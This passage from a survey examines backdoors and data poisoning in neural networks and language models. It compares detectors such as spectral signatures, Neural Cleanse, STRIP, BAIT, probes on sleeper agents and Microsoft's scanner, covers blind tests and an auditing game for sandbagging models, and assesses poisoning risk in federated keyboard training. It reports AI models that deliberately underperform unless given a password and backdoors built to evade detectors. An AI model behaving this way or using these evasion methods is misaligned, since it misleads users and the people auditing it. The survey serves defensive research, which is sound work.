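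The method trains a network on the untrusted data and records the activity of its last hidden layer for every example. For each label, it then reduces each record to a few numbers and splits the examples into two clusters. The clustering algorithm always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the defender has to judge whether the split indicates poisoning, for instance by how far apart the clusters lie. The defender can miss poisoned data or flag clean data. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 leaves no clear separation. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), which studied triggers that arise without poisoning, found many clean sets that separated more clearly than sets with triggered images.

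*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) uses the same hidden-layer records but scores each example separately. For each label, the defender subtracts the average record, finds the direction in which the examples vary most, and removes the examples that lie farthest out along it. In a simplified case, a share $p$ of a label's examples are poisoned, and the trigger shifts their records by a distance $d$. The poison then adds this much variance in the direction of the shift:

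$$p(1-p)\,d^2$$

With $d$ at 10 and 5% of the examples poisoned, the poison adds a variance of 4.75. The defender can detect this if ordinary differences between pictures produce a variance of at most 3 in any direction. If only 0.1% of the examples are poisoned, the poison adds just 0.1, and the defender would remove pictures with unusual lighting instead.

In the original experiments, this filter often removed all the poisoned examples, and the retrained network misclassified triggered images at most 1% more often than a clean one. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on poisoned images that resembled the target class much more closely. The researchers specified which class to search and allowed the filter to flag 135 images to find 100 poisoned ones, but in most tests it found none of them.

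### Searching for a trigger, or watching for one

Neural Cleanse, from 2019, needs the model and some clean images but not the training data. For each label $y$, it searches for a mask $m$ that marks which pixels to change and a pattern $\Delta$ to put there, by minimising

$$\sum_x \text{loss}\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\Delta),\, y\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert$$

The first term is small when the model $f$ gives every altered image the label $y$, and the second increases with the size of the change. Suppose nine of ten labels require a patch of 80 to 120 pixels and the tenth requires only 9 pixels. The tenth is suspicious because a backdoor lets a small change produce one particular label. The method works best on small, compact triggers. In experiments by Lian and colleagues, a backdoor whose trigger was split into pieces in the four corners of the image still worked after the method's repair.

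Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, proposed checking inputs while the model is in use. Their method blends each incoming image with several others and measures how much the model's answers vary, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of blends that receive label $i$. If eight blends of a clean image are spread evenly over four labels, the entropy is 2 bits. If the image contains a trigger and all eight blends receive the attacker's label, the entropy is 0. The defender sets a threshold using clean images and needs access only to the model's outputs. But the test assumes that the trigger works on any image, so a trigger that affects only stop signs may fail once the blend no longer looks like a stop sign.

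### Why free text is harder

Searching for a trigger for each label is practical with ten labels. A chatbot with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token answers, and the defender doesn't know which one the attacker chose, or whether the backdoor has a fixed answer at all. The search can follow a gradient in images because pixels can change gradually, but a word is either in the prompt or not. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that, with words, the quantity being minimised oscillates too severely for the search to settle on a trigger.

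A short phrase may also force an answer in a model that has no backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which should push any good classifier towards calling a review positive. *Lethe* (2025) notes that a topic or a sentence structure can act as the trigger, so there may be no phrase to find.

The other early methods have similar problems. Clustering examples by label works only on labeled data. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extended STRIP to text and audio, but only for models that choose among fixed classes. STRIP is hard to apply to a chatbot's replies because two wordings of the same answer look different, and a harmless question may have a completely predictable answer.

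### Detectors built for language models

In 2024, Anthropic tested a simple run-time detector, called a linear probe, on the sleeper agents that Hubinger's team had trained. The researchers gave a model a question, such as whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and took the difference between its internal activations in the two cases as a direction. They then measured how far each new prompt's activations lay along that direction.

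One such pair gave an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a random prompt that would set off the backdoor scored higher than a random harmless one 99.3% of the time. The pair contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. On a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, the probe correctly found no difference between the two kinds of prompt. However, the best of 1,000 random directions also reached 95.3%, so the backdoor evidently had a very large effect on these models' activations. Anthropic cautions that this effect may come from the way its researchers inserted the backdoors. A probe also reacts only when a triggered prompt arrives, so it can't show beforehand that a model has no backdoor.

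BAIT, a scanner from 2025, looks for the attacker's answer instead of the trigger. A model trained to give one fixed answer will often complete it from the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply to a set of unrelated prompts. If the reply begins with "Visit", an ordinary model will continue differently for each prompt, while a model backdoored to advertise a clinic may name the clinic every time. BAIT flags the model if such a continuation has an average probability above about 0.9.

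BAIT requires token probabilities but not the model's parameters. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), BAIT's developers reported an average AUROC of 0.98 over 153 models, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. BAIT cannot find a backdoor whose output varies, such as one that inserts different security flaws into different programs.

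Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study from Microsoft, instead exploit the tendency of language models to memorise training examples. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.
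2. It extracts the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It adds each string to ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model largely ignores the string while reading the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output departs from its usual answer.
4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and five of six that produced insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner with a false-positive rate of 21% would also do this about one time in 20. The scanner benefits from the fact that an approximate trigger often activates a backdoor. On the smallest model, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time. Microsoft describes the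 scanner as one layer of a defence. It requires the model's files and works best on backdoors with fixed outputs.

The scanner also depends on the model reproducing its poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked this on a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 free outputs was related to it. The check used one sampling setting and short outputs, so it was not a full test of Microsoft's scanner. Still, a trigger without fixed wording leaves the scanner's second step little to extract. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind when they already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

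Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to find triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's parameters from the fine-tuned ones and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. These scores are nearly useless by themselves because two unrelated clean fine-tunes rank the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tunes and picks the token that stands out most.

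That token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. Khilar then defeated the method every time by training only the layers that it doesn't read and filling the layers that it does read with noise, and the backdoor still worked perfectly. Adding the detector's score to the training loss as a penalty also defeated it. Both attacks require control over how the model trains, so someone who can only poison data can't use them. Khilar cites an argument that such an attacker, unlike the supplier in Goldwasser and colleagues' proof, is limited to triggers that a defender could reconstruct.

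| Detector | Access required | Detection | False positives | Who planted the backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probe | Internal activations | AUROC of 99.3% on triggered prompts | No rate at a fixed threshold | Same company |
| BAIT | Token probabilities | AUROC of 0.98 on average | Depends on the threshold | Mostly its developers |
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | 41 of 47 models | 0 of 13 clean models | Its developers, for 45 of 47 |
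| Khilar's method | Parameters, the original model and about five clean fine-tunes | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, none under the strongest attacks | 2 of 6 clean models, or 0 of 6 after rescaling | Its developer |

### When someone else plants the backdoor

Researchers who plant backdoors to test their own detector know what it looks for, and can easily, if unintentionally, choose backdoors that it detects well. They can also adjust thresholds after seeing which models the detector missed. In a blind test, other people choose the triggers, behaviours and clean models, and the detector's developers have to commit to their answers before seeing the results.

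Public benchmarks fall between tests on backdoors that a detector's developers designed and tests on backdoors they could not study beforehand. *LoRAScan* (2026), for example, tested a detector on 75 adapters from a public benchmark that supplied the attacks, triggers and target behaviours.

The largest blind tests come from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA launched in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes 19,264 models that the organisers trained, about half of them with backdoors. Competing teams received some labelled examples and submitted their detectors to NIST, which ran them on models the teams never saw. A team could submit about every 12 hours and improve its score by trial and error, so in most rounds NIST kept a further set of models to check for this.

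Methods that analyse only the parameters were fast and did well on small models when clean models were available for comparison, but they did worse on large models. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) focused on rounds with at least 40 example models for each type of network, far more than the buyer of a single suspicious model would have. Searches for triggers were slow but generally did better as models grew. For models that locate several objects in a picture, existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours per model, when the limit was ten minutes. A faster method, ODSCAN, reached an AUROC of 0.926 in one of these rounds.

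BAIT had an AUROC of 1.00 in the language-model round. After the organisers revised the round, it scored 1.00 again on the first attempt, without tuning. This is the strongest blind result for any language-model detector here, but it covers a narrow kind of backdoor. BAIT's developers describe models from this round in which both the trigger and the answer were fixed sentences. The programme's withheld test sets for detecting backdoors in language models were also small, containing only 12 and 136 models.

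BAIT did less well on other researchers' backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it detected 43%, 77% and 92% of backdoored models in three families, all below their own scanner's rates. These figures do not all fit the six or 12 backdoored models in each family, but they match 3 of 7, 10 of 13 and 12 of 13, so each may include one clean model. The comparison is also hardly neutral, since they developed the competing scanner. However, *MetaBackdoor* (2026) also reports that BAIT completely missed a different kind of backdoor, though it flagged no clean models, and that STRIP gave little warning of that backdoor.

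Reese and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in language models remains an unsolved problem, because abstract concepts or the course of a conversation can act as triggers. They also call false positives a major issue throughout the programme. A badly trained network that keeps confusing two classes can look backdoored. Ordinary training can also teach shortcuts, such as relying on grass to recognise cows, that an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger, so some false alarms point to real faults. Khilar describes another competition in which the methods that used gradients to search for triggers achieved a recall of only about 16%, comparable to sampling sentences at random.

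Auditing games test whether people, as well as software, can find a planted behaviour. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five language models. Two deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, so the password worked like a trigger in reverse. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A blue team had 160 person-hours to find the two underperformers by reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing activations.

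The blue team correctly identified one of the two underperformers, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. The probes, which closely resemble Anthropic's, flagged one underperformer but also responded to the distracting habits. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly. Guessing would get two or three right on average. In an easier practice game, where no one seriously tried to deceive them, the auditors had caught one of two underperformers, mostly by reading and prompting.

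Five models and one team are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the red team could train the deception directly into the models, which an outsider with a few poisoned documents could not. The game shows how much decoys matter. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier blind games did not let the red team design harmless models to cause false alarms. After learning the answers, they tried further methods and found some promising, but they warn that these results are weak evidence of what the blue team could have achieved.

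### When backdoored models are rare

About half the models in TrojAI had backdoors. In a public collection of models the share is probably far smaller, which changes what an alarm means. Suppose that a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. In a collection of 100,000 models:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
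| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (1.8%) are correct. In a test where half the models had backdoors, 95% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. Passing the scan does lower the chance of a backdoor, from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500.

Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would make 47% of alarms correct. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner has a false-positive rate that low, its developers would have to run it on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Microsoft's test used 13 clean models and Khilar's used six. Scanners that recover a trigger have an advantage over those that report only a score, because someone can check an alarm by trying the suggested phrase and seeing whether the model misbehaves.

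Detectors that screen prompts at run time can also raise many false alarms. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which covers models that write by filling in blanks, measured false-positive rates of 5.2% to 7.6% on clean models with the threshold set for 5%. At those rates, a service handling a million ordinary prompts a day would get at least 52,000 false alarms.

### What removal achieves

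Training a model to ignore a known trigger can work well. Reese and colleagues describe a method that did this with reconstructed triggers in text classifiers and cut the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. Blocking the trigger phrase in users' prompts is less reliable, because substitute words can also activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found this in the backdoors it studied.

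Pruning, which deletes the neurons that seem responsible, requires knowing which parts of the network produce the behaviour. These may not be the parts that reveal the backdoor. Khilar restored the original values of every parameter that the detector reads, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found something similar in models that switch languages after a trigger. Internal features that recognised the trigger almost perfectly did not always control the switch, but turning off certain other features suppressed it.

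TrojAI also ran blind tests of removal. Its score multiplies the fraction of the attack that a method removes by the fraction of the model's ability that remains:

$$\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{ability}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ability}_{\text{before}}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate, and the measure of ability for language models was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Cutting the ASR from 80% to 20% while MMLU falls from 60% to 54% would score 0.675, which is the 0.75 reduction in ASR multiplied by the 0.9 of ability retained. The best of seven entries on the language-model leaderboard at the end of 2024 scored 0.52, but the trigger still worked on its repaired models about 66% of the time. An entry labelled as an example scored 0.45 with an ASR of 76%. These figures make sense if the average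 also counts clean models, which had no backdoor to remove, as successes. If so, the best method lowered the ASR only from about 80% to 66%.

Unlearning by further training works best when the new examples directly oppose the planted behaviour, as they did for Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor. In the auditing game, training on a single correct answer to a question from the affected test restored both underperformers' abilities, but training on other tests did not. Attempts at removal can also make backdoors harder to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that this happened when Hubinger's team trained sleeper agents on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

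If backdoors are as rare as in the example above, a developer who repairs every flagged model will mostly repair clean ones. The best entry in the TrojAI tests lowered clean models' MMLU scores by about one percentage point, and the second-best lowered them by about eight. Two others reduced clean models' scores to about 23% and 25%, roughly what guessing among four answers would give.

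## What is known from deployed systems

The number of clients an attacker controls in a deployed system depends on how many devices take part, how the operator admits them and what they cost to acquire, whereas in an experiment researchers choose the number. Google has published unusually detailed figures, mostly about Gboard, its phone keyboard.

### Training a phone keyboard

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) described a system that already ran on tens of millions of Android phones. A phone took part only while it was idle, charging and on an unmetered connection such as wi-fi. The server typically chose a few hundred phones per round from the thousands available.

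Later training rounds were much larger. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty models, each for one language in one country, with at least 6,500 phones per round. The estimated number of phones available to a model ranged from 830,000 for Portuguese in Portugal to 16.6 million for Portuguese in Brazil.

These models are tiny by current standards, with between 2.4 and 6.4 million parameters. In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) put the practical limit on phones at 10 to 20 million parameters and considered models with billions out of reach, even with LoRA adapters. The experiments on federated models with seven billion parameters therefore apply to organisations that pool their data, not to phones.

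Apple also trains neural networks on its customers' devices, in a system that Paulik, Seigel and colleagues (2021) described in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization*. Apple's disclosures can be less informative. For example, *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (2025), a case study that uses Apple's tools, has the words "ABSOLUTE NUMBER" in place of the number of eligible devices.

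### What privacy noise does to an attacker

Google adds noise to Gboard's training to provide differential privacy, a guarantee that the finished model would be almost the same if any one phone had stayed out. Each phone limits its update to a maximum length, which was 5 for British English. The server adds the updates together, then adds random noise to every parameter, with a standard deviation of seven times the maximum length, or 35 for British English.

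One compromised phone that respects the limit can push the sum by at most 5 in any direction, so the noise hides its effect in a single round. But an attacker can keep pushing in the same direction. If 0.1% of phones are compromised, a round of 6,500 includes 6.5 on average, and over 100 rounds they can push the sum by 3,250. Independent noise would grow only to 350, and Google's method correlates the noise between rounds so that it accumulates even more slowly. With 0.01% of phones compromised, the push would be 325, about the same size as independent noise. The noise therefore protects well against a few compromised phones but poorly against a few thousand, unless honest updates undo the change.

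Google also makes each phone wait before it can contribute again. The wait is between two and six days in the models that Xu and colleagues list, and no phone contributed to any of these models more than eight times. An attacker must therefore control many phones instead of using a few repeatedly.

### Realistic compromised shares

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) compared the assumptions in earlier work on untargeted attacks, which try to lower a model's overall accuracy, with what they considered practical. Two of the four researchers worked at Google. The team argued that research on poisoning had assumed far too many compromised clients. They noted that Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones.

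| Quantity | Earlier work | Practical range for phones |
|---|---|---|
| Total clients | 50 to 100 | Thousands to billions |
| Clients per round | All | A small fraction |
| Compromised share, data poisoning | 20% to 50% | At most 0.1% |
| Compromised share, model poisoning | 20% to 50% | At most 0.01% |

The limit for model poisoning is lower because the attacker has to break into each phone's software and keep control of it. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone costs about $25 to buy, and add the cost of evading security checks and paying engineers to keep up with changes in the app. They argue that anyone with this much control over people's phones could make more money by stealing passwords.

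They then tested attacks at these limits against plain averaging. The next table gives the accuracy figures that they highlight.

| Data | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper describes plain averaging as "highly robust", which is hard to reconcile with losses of nine or ten points from 0.01% of clients. Its detailed results also give different losses for handwriting, about five points from data poisoning and about two from model poisoning.

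The evidence for simple defences is stronger. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack with a realistic share of compromised clients lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point. Limiting how much data each client can contribute also worked well against data poisoning. The data-poisoning attacks in the table used at least 20,000 examples per compromised client, while an honest client had about 20 to 50 in the handwriting and CIFAR-10 tests. When compromised clients had at most a thousand times as much data as an honest one, the attacks had a negligible effect on those two datasets, even with 1% of clients compromised.

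Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the resilience of plain averaging to client sampling, because most rounds include no compromised client. But their simulated rounds had only 25 to 50 clients. If 0.01% of clients were compromised, about one in 200 rounds of 50 clients would include a compromised client, compared with nearly half of Gboard's rounds of 6,500. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that larger rounds make model poisoning more effective against plain averaging, since one enormous update is enough to stop the model from learning. Clipping removes that advantage, so Gboard's safety from such attacks depends on the clipping it uses for privacy.

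An attacker also needs fewer phones than the total number of installations suggests, because Google trains separate models for different languages and countries. For Portuguese in Portugal, 0.1% of the device population is 830 phones, which would cost about $21,000 at $25 each. The attacker could then type misleading text into the official app without hacking the phones. Bonawitz and colleagues mention content farms that use genuine phones in this way, but do not address the problem.

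Most importantly, this study did not test backdoors, which honest clients' updates do much less to undo. In the Reddit experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, model replacement reached a 50% success rate with 0.01% of participants, the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical. Data poisoning needed a share well above their 0.1% limit for that kind of attack. The Reddit model used plain averaging, and norm clipping has since stopped similar attacks in other tests, so the comparison does not show that Gboard is vulnerable, only that results on untargeted attacks cannot settle whether it is.

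### Cheaper clients

An attacker might not need to compromise real users' devices. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) compare the cost of compromised clients with that of fake ones, which have no genuine data, in *Fake or Compromised?* They assume that an attacker can rent control of a hacked device, such as a traffic camera, for $1, and that one device in 100 already runs the target application. To get 100 compromised clients, the attacker must therefore rent 10,000 devices for $10,000. To get 100 fake clients, the attacker can install the application on any 100 rented devices, which cost $100.

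Fake clients do less damage than compromised ones because the attacker does not know what honest updates look like. In a hybrid attack, the attacker uses a generative model to imitate the data from a few compromised clients and gives the imitations to the fake clients. The table shows the cost of each attack on CIFAR-10 and the accuracy that remained, with 1,000 original clients and 25 sampled per round. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

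| Compromised clients | Norm clipping, 10% of clients malicious | Median, 20% of clients malicious |
|---|---|---|
| None, all fake | $112, 52.5% | $251, 32.8% |
| 1, the rest fake | $111, 49.5% | $250, 13.3% |
| 3, the rest fake | $300, 46.2% | $300, 11.7% |
| 5, the rest fake | $500, 44.8% | $500, 11.5% |
| All | $10,000, 41.7% | $20,000, 10.6% |

A single compromised client made the fake clients much more harmful under median aggregation, even though it held only one picture of an aeroplane and none from three of the ten classes.

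The prices are assumptions. The attacks were again untargeted and needed a large share of clients. An attacker would have to add about 470,000 fake phones to the 4.2 million real ones to make up 10% of the phones for Spanish in Spain. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that nobody could inject fake clients into Gboard or Siri on that scale, because both have protections against this. Their argument applies better to smaller applications built on other companies' code, whose operators may not check who joins.

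Researchers still disagree about what counts as practical. In *BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024), compromised clients attack by choosing which of their correctly labelled examples to train on. This lowered accuracy under FLTrust by 8.98%. Liu and colleagues call their setting practical, but they allow up to 10% of clients to be compromised, which is 100 times the limit Shejwalkar and colleagues set for data poisoning.

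### Privacy against inspection

Secure aggregation rules out FLAME, FoolsGold and every other detector that compares clients' updates. In 2023, Google used it for only two of the Gboard models, US English and Spanish in Spain, and Xu and colleagues found that it made training notably slower. For the other models, the server could have examined individual clients' updates while it held them. Bonawitz and colleagues designed the server to hold updates only in memory, and only until it had combined them.

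The protocol also weakens clipping. In Google's method, each phone clips its own update before encrypting it, and a compromised phone can skip that step. The limit imposed by the encryption is too loose to replace clipping. Suppose an honest phone's value for one parameter lies between −10 and 10. The sum of 6,500 such values can be anywhere from −65,000 to 65,000, so the protocol has to handle numbers across that whole range. A compromised phone can then submit any number in the range and move the total as far as all the honest phones could together.

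Several partial remedies exist. A phone can attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its update is within the limit without revealing the update. The server can also use a rule that needs only sums, such as the approximate geometric median of Pillutla and colleagues. Google relies on remote attestation, in which the phone's operating system certifies that the device and the app are genuine. Bonawitz and colleagues say this gives "some protection" against poisoning by compromised devices.

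*Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2024) and *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) propose that devices prove how they computed their updates. Such proofs can stop a client from making up an update, but they cannot show whether someone typed the training text in order to poison the model.

Google has since changed the system in a way that could remove much of the conflict. In the new version, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), phones upload encrypted training examples instead of updates. Only approved programs, which are listed in a public log, can decrypt the examples. These programs run on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments, hardware that hides the data from the company operating it.

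Phones no longer compute updates in this system, so a malicious client can poison its data but cannot send a manipulated update or carry out model replacement. A program inside the protected hardware could check each phone's data for signs of poisoning without showing the data to Google. Attackers could read the published parts of such a program, although the operator can keep some of the processing private. Daly and colleagues present the design as a privacy measure and do not test it against poisoned uploads.

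The new system also changes whose data are used in training. When Google trained a Japanese model the old way for 38 days, only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed, and the server was more likely to select phones that were often available. An attacker who controlled 0.1% of the available phones and got all of them selected would have controlled 0.4% of the contributors. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all equally often, so an attacker would gain nothing by keeping their phones available all the time.

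### Systems that learned from hostile users

Attackers have tried to mislead deployed systems that learn from the public. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, described at least four large attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate, hoping the filter would learn from the reports. Google noticed the attempts in the reports. Bursztein did not say whether or how much the attempts changed the filter's parameters.

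Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. People noticed at once because the posts were public. Microsoft did not publish enough detail to determine how much of this was poisoning. Tay produced some of the worst posts when users asked it to repeat their words, which doesn't require changing a model's parameters.

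In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that when it questioned ten leading chatbots, they repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites about a third of the time. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so they could have copied the claims from search results rather than learned them in training.

Some campaigns now openly target training data. In January 2026, *The Register* reported that the organisers of one, Poison Fountain, were asking website owners to serve corrupted text to AI companies' crawlers. The finding that 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor makes it more plausible that such a campaign could work, but the campaign itself is evidence only of intent. To show an effect, someone would have to find a model that had trained on the text and behaved differently as a result.

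### Open training runs

Public training runs let strangers contribute more directly than federated training of keyboard apps does. In 2025, Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Anyone with suitable hardware could join and generate answers for the model to learn from, while machines trusted by the company updated the parameters. The company checked compressed records of the model's internal activity to confirm that contributors had run the right model.

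This arrangement prevents strangers from submitting manipulated updates, but their answers still shape the model, and Blagoev and colleagues used this route in their experiments. Checking which model a contributor ran helps guard against cheating on the computation, but it does not show that the finished model is free of planted behaviour.

### Why a backdoor might go unreported

A backdoor in a keyboard would be much harder to see than spammers' reports or Tay's posts. If it changes the suggested word after one phrase, and that phrase precedes one suggestion in 100,000, it changes at most 0.001% of suggestions. Google compares new keyboard models in live tests, using measures such as typing speed and how often people accept a suggestion. The smallest change in accuracy that Xu and colleagues list is 0.11%. A user who noticed the changed suggestion would probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

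A backdoor would also be hard to investigate afterwards, because the server that Bonawitz and colleagues describe keeps no record of individual updates. This protects users, but it means that nobody can trace a backdoor to the phones it came from. Operators also have little reason to publicise a backdoor they find and fix themselves. A lack of reports would therefore be weak evidence that no backdoors exist.

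### Official guidance

Official guidance treats poisoning as a known risk but does not set a level of protection that systems must reach. NIST's voluntary 2025 taxonomy describes attacks, possible defences and the limits of those defences. In joint advice on AI data security issued in May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand recommended recording where data come from and using digital signatures and checksums to detect changes. These measures reveal tampering with a dataset after its publication, but they do not detect poisoning that was present from the start. The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Once the relevant provisions apply, Article 15(5) will require measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and on pretrained components.
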